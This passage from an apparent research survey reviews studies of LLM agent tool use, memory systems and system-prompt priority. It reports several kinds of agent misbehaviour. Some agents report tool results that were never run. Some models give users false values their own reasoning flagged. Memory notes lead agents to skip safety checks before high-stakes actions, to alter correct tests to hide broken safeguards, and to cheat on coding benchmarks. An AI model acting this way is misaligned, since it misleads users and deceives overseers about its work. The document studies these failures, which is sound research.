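The 35.7% share of bridge evidence largely follows from two other figures. Only 3.3% of the documents improved the static answer, so nearly every document with a utility above 1.4 counts as bridge evidence. As Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out, 36.85% of documents had a utility above 1.4, so if the two measures were unrelated, the share of bridge evidence would be 0.967 × 36.85%, or 35.6%.

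The utility scores may be mostly noise. Their mean was 1.391, just below the value that indicates no effect. On average, deleting a document added 0.13 turns but slightly improved the agent's answer and its next search. Many answers still changed, because the changes in F1 had a standard deviation of 0.41, which is possible only if at least 17% of the deletions changed the answer's score.

This pattern could come from a mixture of helpful documents and distractors, or from random variation between runs. Replaying some runs without deleting anything would distinguish the two, but the paper reports no such replays. The researchers set the temperature to 0 and expect any remaining randomness to matter little over so many observations. That is reasonable for an average, but not for the share of documents above a threshold. If randomness pushes a useless document above 1.4, that document counts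 as bridge evidence, and another document falling below 1.4 doesn't cancel it out.

The remaining randomness can be considerable. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) ran GPT-4o-mini twice on the same tasks at temperature 0, and the two runs disagreed on about 15% of the labels. The model and set-up were different, so the figure is only a rough guide.

The published counts allow a comparison that is less sensitive to noise:

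| Effect on the static answer | Observations | Share with utility above 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Improved it | 770 | 34.0% |
| Did not improve it | 22,552 | 36.9% |

A large advantage for the 770 would have been hard to miss, even with the noise. If a fifth of them had been essential and the rest had behaved like other documents, about half of the 770 would have scored above 1.4. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that static usefulness did not identify the documents this agent depended on. Some of the 770 may have been replaceable, because the agent could find the same fact in another passage or a later search. The experiment does not show that the agent depended on a third of what it read.

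Because static usefulness varied so little, the researchers repeated the comparison using two search scores instead, from BM25 and a reranker. Across the 9,600 observations in which both scores were high or both were low, the correlation with utility was −0.016. This measure varies much more than static usefulness, since 27% of the documents score high, but the check uses the same noisy utility scores.

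They also found that the share of bridge evidence rose from 22% in two-turn replays to 42% in four-turn replays. They warn against concluding from this that harder questions need more bridge evidence, because extra turns in a replay raise the utility score by definition.

### Names that reach the next query

To find out how bridge evidence might work, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues traced names from the search results into the agent's next query. They compared *discriminative* names, which were concentrated in the documents that support the correct answer, with names that appeared only in other documents. Discriminative names appeared in full in the next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the others. Counting any single-word match raised these figures to 14.4% and 8.2%.

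This result comes from the original runs, so replay noise can't explain it. It shows that the agent's queries tend to contain names from useful documents, which fits the Lingle example. But the agent did not necessarily get those names from the documents. A question that compares two films already names both, so the agent would probably search for them even without reading the supporting documents about them. The method, as described, doesn't exclude such names. A stronger test would change the name in a passage and check whether the next query changes too.

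The names also don't explain which documents counted as bridge evidence. With a stricter utility threshold of 1.6, names from bridge documents reached the next query in 3.2% of cases, compared with 4.5% for documents that were useless on both measures. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues suggest that unimportant names dilute the figure for bridge documents. But even among discriminative names, those from bridge documents reached the next query no more often than those from documents that were useful on both measures (5.1% against 6.2%). The researchers treat this part of the experiment as inconclusive. Such a result would be expected if noise produced many of the bridge labels.

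### When agents accept wrong results

A tool can return false information in response to a perfectly good call. The call still gets full marks, whether the agent checks the result or copies it. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested what 14 models do in this situation with three tools:

- **Web search.** The models answered 418 factual questions. The researchers edited the search results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one.
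- **A sub-agent.** The models asked another AI system to summarise research papers and novels. The researchers replaced one main claim in each summary, for example by stating that the Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses convolution instead of attention.
- **A code executor.** The models used a program to solve 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers made each number in its output up to twice as large or as little as half as large, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

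The *adoption rate* is the share of cases in which the final answer contains the false content, out of those in which a tool delivered it. The *override rate* is the adoption rate for items that the model had answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool. These are the averages over the 14 models:

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption, plausible error | Override, plausible error | Adoption, implausible error |
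|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% | 12.6% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 27.3% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 24.5% |

For web search, the implausible error was the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the chancellor's name. For the code executor, it was a number off by a factor of 2 to 101. For the sub-agent, the researchers added a false claim but kept the true ones, so "implausible" fits that column less well.

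The override rate is a closer measure of causal influence than the adoption rate, because it measures how often the tool's output replaces an answer the model could have given by itself. But an override isn't necessarily a mistake. A model that solves 90% of a set of problems by itself will be right more often if it uses the answers of a program that is almost never wrong. Likewise, a model whose training ended last year should usually use a newer search result about who holds an office.

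That excuse doesn't apply to facts that never change. Without searching, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several changed their answer to Albert II when given the edited results. Across all questions with permanent answers, the override rate was still 53.9%.

The edited searches were harder for the models to reject than most real errors would be. The researchers removed the correct answer from the results and gave every later search the same false one, so the models never saw two sources disagree. The 68.0% figure therefore applies to a search tool that is consistently wrong, and a single bad page among good ones would probably mislead fewer models.

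The average for the code executor also combines two very different cases. Models adopted the false number 56.3% of the time when it kept its sign, but only 14.7% of the time when the sign was reversed. They could recognise an obviously wrong result, but an error of a few per cent is hard to notice without redoing the calculation.

Resistance to one tool's errors didn't carry over to another's. Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, had an override rate of 4.7% with the code executor and 59.1% with web search. Stronger models were also susceptible. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had adoption rates of 49% to 59% and override rates of 33% to 40%.

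Errors can also build up from one step to the next. In another test with six models, the agent had to find a literary fact, use a table to convert it to a number, and run a calculation in the code executor. Accuracy was over 98% when the tools worked and between 20% and 26% when both the retrieved fact and the calculation were false.

### Doubts that don't reach the answer

Some models repeated a false tool result even when their reasoning pointed out a problem. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning of two Qwen models in cases where they had adopted a false number from the code executor. The reasoning mentioned some conflict in 88% of these cases for one model and 96% for the other, though this includes remarks about rounding and formatting. It contained the correct value in 73% and 64%, respectively. Stated reasons are an incomplete record of what influenced an answer, but in this last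 group they show that the model had the correct number and still gave the user the false one.

Models rarely told users about these doubts. When they adopted false content from the search tool or the code executor, only 4.2% of their answers included a warning, and Muse Glimmer alone gave two thirds of the warnings. But nearly every model made more tool calls when the code executor returned false numbers. A strict tool-call score might penalise these extra calls, even though they can indicate that the agent is checking its work.

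Six models adopted a false number in 40.2% of cases when it appeared as the code executor's output, compared with 1.8% when the same number was in the user's message. The tool version also told the models to use the tool, so the source may not account for the whole gap. Moving search results and summaries to the user's message made little difference.

The researchers then tried three extra instructions on the same six models. *Compare* tells the model to weigh the result against what it already knows. *Verify* tells it to run a different kind of check if the result conflicts with its knowledge or the task. *Disclose* tells it to report conflicting evidence to the user. The table gives the adoption rate with false results, followed by accuracy with correct ones:

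| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% / 94.2% | 39.0% / 68.1% | 40.2% / 99.8% |
| Compare | 67.6% / 90.9% | 29.3% / 63.7% | 31.2% / 100.0% |
| Verify | 70.0% / 94.2% | 35.2% / 69.9% | 30.4% / 99.9% |
| Disclose | 72.0% / 93.3% | 38.0% / 66.4% | 38.6% / 99.9% |

*Verify* reduced adoption for all three tools without making the models less accurate when the tools worked. The reductions were modest, but verification had little chance of succeeding in this experiment because a second search returned the same false answer, a second summary was identical to the first, and the code executor distorted every calculation by the same factor. An independent source might help much more. In the refund shop, for example, an agent that doubts a delivery date could check the courier's system as well as the shop's.

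Other remedies had small or inconsistent effects. Labelling search results as low-reliability reduced adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%. Several kinds of further training either barely reduced adoption or made the models less accurate when the search results were correct.

### The right value in a file the agent doesn't open

An agent can also go wrong when the tool works correctly. Many systems save long tool outputs to files, and the agent opens the parts it needs. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects answers, using a program that simulates the chemistry of water and minerals. For each of 158 multiple-choice questions, the agents had to set up a simulation, run it and choose an answer. The wrong options often differed from the correct one only in the last digit.

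Each simulation produced a report. In one condition, the report went straight into the agent's context, shortened if it exceeded 100,000 characters. In the other, the agent received a table of contents and had to open the sections it wanted. Agents could also ask the program to write chosen values to a separate file with more digits.

With the table of contents, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did not open the report in 42% to 60% of runs. They usually read their own files, then often truncated numbers they should have rounded. In one run, the agent's file gave a pH of 2.75065 and the report gave 2.751, the correct option. The agent read only its own file and chose 2.750. In cases like this, where rounding leads to the correct option and truncating to a wrong one, GPT-5.2 chose wrongly in 26 of 35 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1 of 35.

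The simulator gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. Zhang and colleagues could therefore rerun all 11,007 simulator calls and locate each failure without a human or AI judge. They split accuracy into stages:

$$\text{accuracy} = p \times s \times c + u$$

Here $p$ is the share of runs in which the agent computed the correct value, $s$ is how often it then saw that value, $c$ is how often it answered correctly after seeing it, and $u$ is the share of correct answers given without seeing it. These are the results for GPT-5.2, with the stages calculated for the 137 questions that have numerical answers:

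| How the agent received the report | Never read it | Computed the value ($p$) | Saw it ($s$) | Answered with it ($c$) | Accuracy, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In its context | 0% | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% | 67.7% |
| Table of contents | 60.3% | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% | 58.0% |
| Table of contents, told to round correctly | 55.1% | 66.4% | 89.0% | 81.5% | 59.5% |
| Table of contents, told to answer from the report | 0% | 63.1% | 95.4% | 98.8% | 66.8% |

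The agent computed the correct value about equally often in every condition, so a score for its simulator calls would hardly have changed. Most of the loss in accuracy came after it had seen the value. Telling it to round correctly didn't help, but telling it which file to trust almost restored its accuracy. The same instruction about which file to trust also raised GPT-5.1's accuracy, though not quite to the level it reached with the report in its context.

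To isolate the effect of delivery, the researchers took GPT-5.2's runs on 131 of the questions and stopped each one after the first successful simulation. They then continued each run three times with the report in the context and three times with the table of contents. Average accuracy was 71.2% with the report and 61.8% with the table of contents, a difference of 9.4 points (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 14.5). This design is stronger than comparing one original run with one altered replay, as in the bridge evidence experiment, because random variation affects both sets of continuations equally.

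Part of the loss comes from questions where the last digit matters. When Zhang and colleagues counted answers with cut-off digits as correct, GPT-5.2's loss shrank from 8.4 to 2.8 points in a comparison of complete runs. GPT-5.1's loss shrank only from 10.8 to 8.5 points, partly because the model sometimes computed the correct value but never read it.

Final accuracy can also hide the problem. GPT-5.4 was about equally accurate with either form of delivery, even though it skipped the report in 42% of runs with the table of contents. It computed the correct value more often in that condition, which made up for the answers it lost later. When the researchers told it to answer from the report, its accuracy rose from about 74% to 81.6%.

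### How one wrong argument spreads

Gurram measured what happens when a tool call runs with a wrong *argument*, a value that the call passes to the tool. The agents used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. After the model wrote its first call, Gurram's software replaced one argument with a valid but wrong one. For example, it might change London to Manchester, and the agent would receive the result for Manchester. Each altered run had a matching run of the same task without the change.

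A program then checked whether the agent had run the right calls with the right arguments, left the calendar or order system in the right state, and given correct values in its answer. Over 1,085 pairs from seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, an increase of 22.0 points. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and all its calls were valid, errors rose by 44.7 points. Those pairs were selected by what happened after the change, so the 44.7-point increase is descriptive.

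The change turned 286 correct runs into errors and only 47 errors into correct runs, so random variation doesn't explain the increase. In the bridge evidence experiment, by contrast, gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

Part of the effect comes from the definition of an error, which includes any run where the agent never repeats the call with the right argument, regardless of its answer. This was the recorded reason for 157 of the 286 new errors. But in 135 of those 157, the answer also failed the check on its values, so the definition alone accounts for only 22 of the new errors.

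A tool-call score could easily miss these errors. In 152 of the 157 runs, the agent wrote the correct arguments and the error occurred afterwards. In the refund shop, for example, the agent might request order 1042 and receive the record for order 1024. A score based on the agent's request would be perfect, and only a log of the call that ran would show the error.

The reference calls, which are stored as the correct answers, may also be wrong. In 360 of the 945 tasks that the program could check, the reference calls contradicted the user's request, for example by naming a different product. Gurram therefore worked out the correct calls from the requests.

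Judging only the final answers hid most of the effect. Three AI judges, deciding by majority, found that errors rose by only 2.5 points on the same pairs. Their reference texts described the tasks, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", without giving the correct values. A simple text comparison showed errors falling by 3.2 points, because an answer about the wrong city can still share words with the reference.

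### Results from calls that never ran

Some agents reported results without running any tool. Gurram found this in 0% to 42.5% of runs across 13 models, using a rule that probably misses about a third of the cases.

In 469 runs with commercial models, no tool ran, largely because of the software around the model. In 462 of them, the model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output, and the software accepted the answer and ended the run before executing the call. Such a run could get full marks on a tool-call score based on the model's text, even though the model made up the temperature or appointment it reported.

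These runs can also make a model look robust. Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 94% of the unaltered tasks that the program could check. Replacing an argument raised its error rate by only 0.6 percentage points, because there was usually no call to alter. The text comparison accepted 63.4% of the model's answers on the unaltered tasks, but the program accepted only 5.6%.

The rates apply to each model as run with this software, and many of the models are now old. Qwen2.5-14B issued tool calls in 61% of runs here and in 93.5% when it used its built-in tool-call format. A developer can prevent much of this by stopping the model after it writes a call, or by rejecting any final answer that comes with a call that hasn't run.

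## Memory: finding the right record and using it properly

A model normally receives a tool's output soon after the call, but a memory may be months old and often records what a user once said. A memory can also be reused in many later conversations, so one bad record can affect many decisions.

A typical memory system extracts short statements from a conversation, stores them in a database, retrieves the ones that match a new request, and inserts them into the context. Suppose a customer tells the refund shop's agent, "You always refund electronics," and the agent replies that the shop does so only within 60 days. The extraction step might save only the customer's statement. When the same customer later asks about broken headphones, the retriever correctly finds the note, but the model's context now contains a false claim without the agent's correction.

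### What memory benchmarks score

Most memory benchmarks place facts in a long conversation, ask about one of them at the end and grade the answer. LoCoMo and LongMemEval, two of the best known, work this way. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that the system can tell from such a question what to look for, so the benchmark can't test whether it can judge when to retrieve something.

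Recall should predict the scores on these tests well, because a model can rarely guess a fact that someone invented for the test, and once it has the fact, it usually only needs to repeat it. In a preliminary study for *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang and colleagues ran Mem0, a widely used memory system, on LoCoMo, LongMemEval and two similar benchmarks. A judge model decided whether the retrieved memories contained enough evidence for the answer. Depending on the benchmark, 47.4% to 66.1% of samples had too little evidence and a wrong answer, while only 5.8% to 13.7% had enough evidence and a wrong answer.

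The second range is low partly because retrieval failed so often. On each benchmark, at most 52.6% of the samples can have had sufficient evidence, so the model must have answered at least 11% of those wrongly. A better retriever would reduce retrieval errors, so mistakes in using the memories would make up a larger share of the total. The study covered only one memory system, but it supports the view that recall predicts these scores because of how people build the tests.

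### Memories that should not decide the answer

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Xiang and colleagues call it *memory-induced* when the pressure comes from a stored belief or preference that the user hasn't repeated in the current request. Their benchmark has five tasks. In three of them, the memory shouldn't decide the answer:

- **Objective facts.** The user associates Australia with Sydney, and the question is about the capital.
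- **Scope.** The user likes the cheapest way to travel, but this trip includes tired parents, one of whom has knee pain.
- **Conflict with evidence.** The user prefers a familiar AI model for summarising financial reports, but the evidence shows that another one is more accurate.

The other two tasks require memory. In one, the model must follow a preference that replaced an older one, and in the other it must tailor a recommendation to the user's taste.

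These are the results for objective facts. The sycophancy rate is the share of answers that follow the misleading memory:

| Context | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Qwen3-8B sycophancy | DeepSeek-V4-Flash accuracy | DeepSeek-V4-Flash sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.1% | 27.4% | 74.3% | 18.7% |
| Whole past conversation | 30.6% | 44.7% | 61.7% | 32.7% |
| Seven memory systems (range) | 26.0–36.0% | 44.5–64.7% | 56.3–63.4% | 32.0–42.7% |

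Both models sometimes gave the misleading answer without any memory, so the memory's influence is the increase over the first row. For DeepSeek, the increase is 13 to 24 percentage points. Providing the whole conversation did about as much harm as using the better memory systems.

Good retrieval did not prevent these errors. In the conflict task, a system called A-Mem retrieved both the evidence and the conflicting preference in almost every case. Qwen3-8B then answered 25.9% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek answered 82.6%, although a recall score would be close to perfect for both.

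Retrieving more was sometimes associated with worse answers. When a user had changed a preference and Mem0 retrieved only the new version, Qwen3-8B answered correctly in 53.1% of cases. When Mem0 retrieved the old version too, accuracy was 26.4%. The gap was smaller for DeepSeek, at 69.6% against 55.6%. Mem0 may have retrieved both versions more often for harder questions, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of the old preference. Deleting the old version from the same contexts and comparing accuracy would measure that effect.

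With Qwen3-8B and three of the memory systems, 61% to 62% of errors came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. On the four older benchmarks, the published ranges imply that this share was at most 22%. But Xiang and colleagues kept their conversations to about ten turns to make retrieval easy. Both shares therefore depend on how the tests were designed, and neither measures how often a deployed assistant misuses what it retrieves.

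Xiang and colleagues added an instruction telling the model to use preferences only where appropriate and not to let them override facts. With the whole conversation in context, this raised DeepSeek's accuracy on the conflict task from 59.7% to 91.3% but lowered its accuracy on personalised recommendations from 60.3% to 43.3%.

Asking "Are you sure?" after the answer was worse, lowering DeepSeek's average accuracy by 27 points when the model was given the whole conversation. The question seems to have made the model abandon good answers in general. On changed preferences, accuracy fell by 29 points, but use of the outdated preference rose by less than 4 points. On objective facts, the question reduced sycophancy from 32.7% to 23.0%. These results fit this explanation better than the researchers' conclusion that the question reinforces answers shaped by memory.

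### Accurate memories that mislead

Storing only accurate memories may not solve the problem. In a pilot experiment for *MemAdapter*, Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) selected items in which the memory was accurate, harmless and relevant, and in which the model could work out the answer without it. Adding the memory lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%.

The pilot had only 75 items, 25 from each of three benchmarks, so the drop is from 72 correct answers to 58. The number of correct answers fell by seven, four and three on the three benchmarks. All 14 new errors followed the memory, and no wrong answer became right. Chance is unlikely to produce such a one-sided result, even in a small sample.

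The size of the drop is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the items come from benchmarks built to provoke this failure. For one of them, *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write many variations of memories and questions, and used a search algorithm that favoured the combinations most likely to make three target models fail. On the resulting sycophancy items, the median failure rate of 18 models was 97%. Ning and colleagues also rewrote some items to fit their criteria. Their pilot is good evidence that an accurate, relevant memory can mislead a model, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

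The proposed remedy works after retrieval. The model first generates situations in which each memory would be misleading, then determines what the memory may support in the current task, and finally writes an answer and checks it against those limits. On MemSyco-Bench, DeepSeek's average accuracy across five memory systems ranged from 37.0% to 71.9% without the remedy and from 85.5% to 90.5% with it. The retrieved memories were the same in both cases, so retrieval scores could not have shown the improvement.

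With a memory system called LightMem, accuracy on the conflict task rose from 4.3% to 97.0%. This is puzzling because when Xiang and colleagues tested LightMem with the same model, it retrieved the evidence in under 1% of these cases. The evidence may have reached the model in some other way in the later experiment. The method may also have made the model less likely to follow any remembered preference, which would be enough to pass a task where the preference is always wrong. But that alone wouldn't explain why accuracy on personalised recommendations with LightMem rose from 35.0% to 77.0%.

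### What extraction leaves out

The trouble can start before retrieval, when the system decides what to write down. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated conversations in which a user expresses a plausible misconception to an assistant. They then asked a related question with no context, with the whole conversation, or with the memories that one of three commercial systems had extracted from it. Their sycophancy rate is the share of initially correct answers that switch to the option the user's misconception favours. These are the rates for GPT-5.2:

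| Context | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (answered again) | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The first row shows how much the answers vary between runs. On moral questions, Mem0's memories added an average of only 47 tokens to the prompt, so a longer context can't explain the effect. A note of a sentence or two changed far more answers than the conversation it came from did.

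Bensal and colleagues varied the conversations to find out why. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the user's mistaken view and 42.1% when it had argued against it. Mem0 extracts mainly from what the user says, so it apparently didn't record the assistant's objections. When the user accepted the correction, the rate fell to 6.9%. Zep, which also keeps some of the assistant's replies, did better when the assistant objected (15.7%) than when it agreed (24.8%).

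Memories can also correct a model. When the user had been right and the model initially wrong, Mem0's memories led it to the right answer in 86.7% of the moral cases. GPT-5.2 answers about 95% of the 200 moral questions correctly without help, so that figure is probably based on around ten questions. Still, it is consistent with the model tending to adopt what is in the memory, whether or not it is true.

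The researchers also separated the memories' content from the way the prompt presents them. They inserted either the extracted memories or the original conversation, and used either a prompt that introduces the text as memories or a minimal one. These are the sycophancy rates on moral questions:

| Content | Minimal prompt | Memory prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted memories | 27.7% | 31.2% |

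Extraction raised the rate by 15 and 10 points with the two prompts. The memory prompt also raised the rate by 9 points when used with the original conversation, even though the content was the same. The prompt may therefore cause part of the harm that people attribute to extraction.

The most useful result for a developer comes from three attempts to improve Mem0. Bensal and colleagues measured both sycophancy and ordinary recall, using a multiple-choice version of LoCoMo:

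| Version | Sycophancy, moral questions | Recall benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| With a warning that memories may be mere opinions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| With the assistant's turns included in extraction | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| With summaries in place of extracted memories | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Recall scores differ by about 3 points across the four versions, while the sycophancy rate falls by more than two thirds. The versions would look similar to a developer who compared only their recall.

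Neither of the last two versions is ready for a product. Mem0 often merged the assistant's corrections into the user's own views, which would confuse any later personalisation. The summaries have no way to reconcile new information with old, so contradictions would build up as the history grew. Bensal and colleagues suggest that extraction should instead record both positions and who held each one.

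### Notes that agents write for themselves

Some agents write their own memory files as they work. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when such a note is carried into a different situation. In the first experiment, an agent did small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note. In a new session, it received the note and a simulated task with much higher stakes, such as a large payment, where a check would have revealed a problem.

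Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check in under 1% of runs. With their own notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the set of tasks. With the raw transcripts of the same chores, the rates were 10% to 60%.

Notes also changed how models judged a user's work. Some came from conversations in which the user described a painful event and asked for kindness. Others came from users who had suffered because someone approved their work without checking it. The new task had nothing to do with either event:

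| Note from | Later judgement | Model | Without memory | With the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for kindness | Prefers the user's weaker poem | Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 55% |
| Request for kindness | Misses an error in the user's maths | Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 29% |
| Complaint about lax feedback | Finds a flaw in a sound argument | Opus 4.7 | about 1% | 60% |
| Complaint about lax feedback | Prefers the user's stronger poem | Opus 4.7 | 55% | 24% |

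Memory can therefore make a model too harsh as well as too agreeable. The figure of 60% comes from only 40 arguments, but all five Claude models in the experiment reported nonexistent flaws far more often with these notes.

In the last experiment, agents rightly repaired outdated software tests and kept notes on the procedure. They then met a correct test that failed because a security check or other safeguard was broken. Sonnet 5 altered the test to hide the defect in 82.3% of runs with its notes, 3.2% without memory, and 0.8% with the raw transcripts. The transcripts record the same repairs, so the difference probably arises because the notes turn those repairs into a rule.

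The effect varied widely between models. On a public benchmark of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, notes raised Opus 4.8's rate of cheating from 29% to 74%, but Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%. Each model wrote its own notes, so Fable 5 may have written better notes or applied them more carefully.

A model judge rated 93% of 599 permission notes as broader than what the user had said, but the ratings didn't consistently predict how often the agent acted unsafely. Liang and colleagues conclude that checking the text of the notes isn't enough to find the dangerous ones, so a developer would also have to run the agent with and without the notes.

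The software loaded every note automatically, so these experiments measure a note's effect once it is in the context. A selective retriever might leave out a note about deleting files when the task is a payment, but it would be more likely to include a note such as "does not want to be asked for confirmation", which seems relevant to almost any task.

### Choosing memories by their predicted utility

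If relevance doesn't show which memories will help, a system could try to predict their utility. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemCredit*, did this for agents that take many steps. They define the *credit* of a memory $m_i$ as

$$\Delta_i(S) = V(S \cup \{m_i\}) - V(S)$$

where $S$ is a set of other memories in the context and $V$ is the expected result when the agent acts with that context. The same memory can have a different credit at each step and with each set $S$.

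They estimated credits in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. They restored the simulation to the same state twice, let the agent choose an action once with a particular memory and once without it, and compared the two actions' scores. An action scored +1 if it completed the task, −1 if it was impossible or repeated an earlier failure, and 0 otherwise.

Removing the memory made no difference to the score in 86.9% of 1,041 such comparisons on 45 tasks. The average credit was 0.176 just after a failure and 0.029 at other times. Across all the comparisons, the correlation between a memory's relevance and its credit was −0.011.

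The scoring probably misses some influence. If a memory leads the agent from one harmless action to a much better one, its credit is still 0 unless the better action finishes the task immediately, so the 86.9% doesn't mean that the memories had no effect on behaviour. Most credits are also calculated by removing one memory from the full set, so duplicates get a credit of 0. Guo and colleagues ran each pair only once, and the resulting noise pulls a correlation towards zero.

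The near-zero correlation also combines opposite results from two subsets of the data. The correlation was −0.191 in a subset that covered 11 tasks in depth and +0.135 in one that covered 44 tasks in less depth. The confidence interval for the second figure, 0.062 to 0.209, excludes zero. Relevance may be a weak guide to utility across a wide range of tasks, but how useful it is seems to depend on which tasks a developer tests.

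Guo and colleagues then trained a set of decision trees to predict credit from information available before the action, such as a memory's age, its type and its overlap with memories already chosen. Relevance still has a role, because a relevance search first finds a pool of candidates. The system then adds the candidate with the highest predicted credit per token, recalculates the rest and repeats until the space is full or no candidate seems useful. These are the success rates on 134 new ALFWorld tasks with Qwen3.6-27B:

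| How the system chose memories | 500 tokens of memory | 750 tokens of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 65.7% | 81.3% |
| MemArbiter | 82.8% | 85.8% |
| Predicted utility averaged with relevance | 78.4% | 88.1% |
| Predicted utility, all features | 84.3% | 88.8% |
| Predicted utility, no explicit failure features | 86.6% | 90.3% |

Selecting memories by predicted utility beat keyword search by 20.9 points with the smaller limit and 9.0 points with the larger one, so choosing well matters more when few memories fit. Including relevance in the final ranking lowered the success rate, so relevance was more useful for finding candidate memories than for choosing between them.

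The evidence for learned credits in particular is weaker. MemArbiter, an earlier method, sorts memories by function and uses preset signals to decide which to show. With 500 tokens, it completed 111 tasks, against 116 for the better of the two versions of the new method that the researchers tried. A single run's success rate can also vary by up to 3 points. Much of the gain over keyword search may therefore be possible without measuring credits.

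The advantage mostly carried over to other models, but keyword search did slightly better with GPT-5.4 and a limit of 50 steps per task. A developer who changes the model should therefore check whether the predicted credits still help.

### How often the past matters

All these experiments use tasks written for testing. Behnam and colleagues instead studied ten people's real conversations with an AI companion, totalling 27,218 messages over up to 120 days. The participants consented, and the researchers rewrote the messages to protect their identities. Models labelled which earlier messages each reply needed, and people audited the labels.

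In a random sample of 1,169 user messages, only 40 (3.4%) needed anything from outside the current exchange. The share falls to 1.3% without the cases where the earlier message was still visible on the screen. These rates come from one companion app, and three of the ten people contributed none of the 40 messages. A coding agent or a refund desk might need earlier information much more often.

When a message depended on earlier ones, the furthest was typically more than 2,000 messages back. An average retrieval score does not show this. Across all test items that needed an earlier message, taking the five most recent messages found a needed one 95.9% of the time. For distant messages, this method succeeded in 2.2% of cases and keyword search in 24.8%.

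The researchers also compared replies with different contexts, scoring each from 0 to 2 by how well it matched a reference reply:

| Context | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.43 |
| Ten messages from keyword search | 1.43 |
| Ten most recent messages | 1.63 |

On average, retrieved messages were no better than no context. But on the 167 items where the reply depended on particular earlier messages, replacing the last three messages with the needed ones raised the score by 0.46. Predicting which messages needed earlier context was difficult. A model given the new message and the three before it scored 0.53 on this task, where 0.5 is chance.

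The label on the context also affected the replies. When the prompt called the ten retrieved messages "retrieved memories" instead of earlier turns from the chat, the model drew on the past 10 to 14 percentage points more often. This happened even when the message it was answering needed nothing from the past. Relabelling the ten most recent messages had no clear effect.

Such a shift could matter more than recall in an app like this one, where about 34 of every 1,000 messages would need the past. If the label raised the use of memory by 10 percentage points throughout, about 97 more of the other 966 replies would bring up the past unnecessarily, nearly three times the number of messages for which retrieval could help. A benchmark in which every question needs a stored fact would not count any of these unnecessary replies.

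## System prompts: following instructions and side effects on decisions

A memory enters the context only when the software loads it, but the system prompt is part of every request. One badly chosen line in the refund agent's system prompt can therefore affect every customer.

Several parties often write a system prompt. The company that trained the model may supply a base prompt, and the business that deploys the model adds its own instructions. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position is Power* that each party usually sees only its own part, and that users see neither.

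*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) collected system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store and HuggingChat, two sites that host custom assistants, to find out what they contain. The prompts set personalities, output formats and background facts. They also contain *guardrails*, which are rules that a tester can mark as passed or failed, such as "respond only in English". The prompts had an average of 5.1 guardrails each.

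### Compliance and priority

Besides instruction compliance, developers usually measure priority, which is how often the model follows the system prompt when the user's request conflicts with it. Models learn this priority imperfectly in training, and no code enforces it.

Mu and colleagues tested models with 14 prompts based on real ones. They wrote 239 user messages, some of which conflicted with the prompt. Another 504 test cases tried to distract the model with examples of an unrelated task, such as translation. These are some of the pass rates:

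| Model | Handwritten messages | Distracting examples |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 83.3% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.3% | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.9% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after further training | 66.9% | 81.0% |

The further training used realistic system prompts, with examples of better and worse responses. It made a small model as good as GPT-4o on the handwritten messages and much better than GPT-4o on the distracting ones.

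*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on direct conflicts between the system prompt and the user. For example, the system prompt might ask for at least ten sentences while the user asks for fewer than five. The models followed such instructions 74.8% to 90.8% of the time when given only one. When the two instructions conflicted, they obeyed the system prompt in only 9.6% to 45.8% of cases on average.

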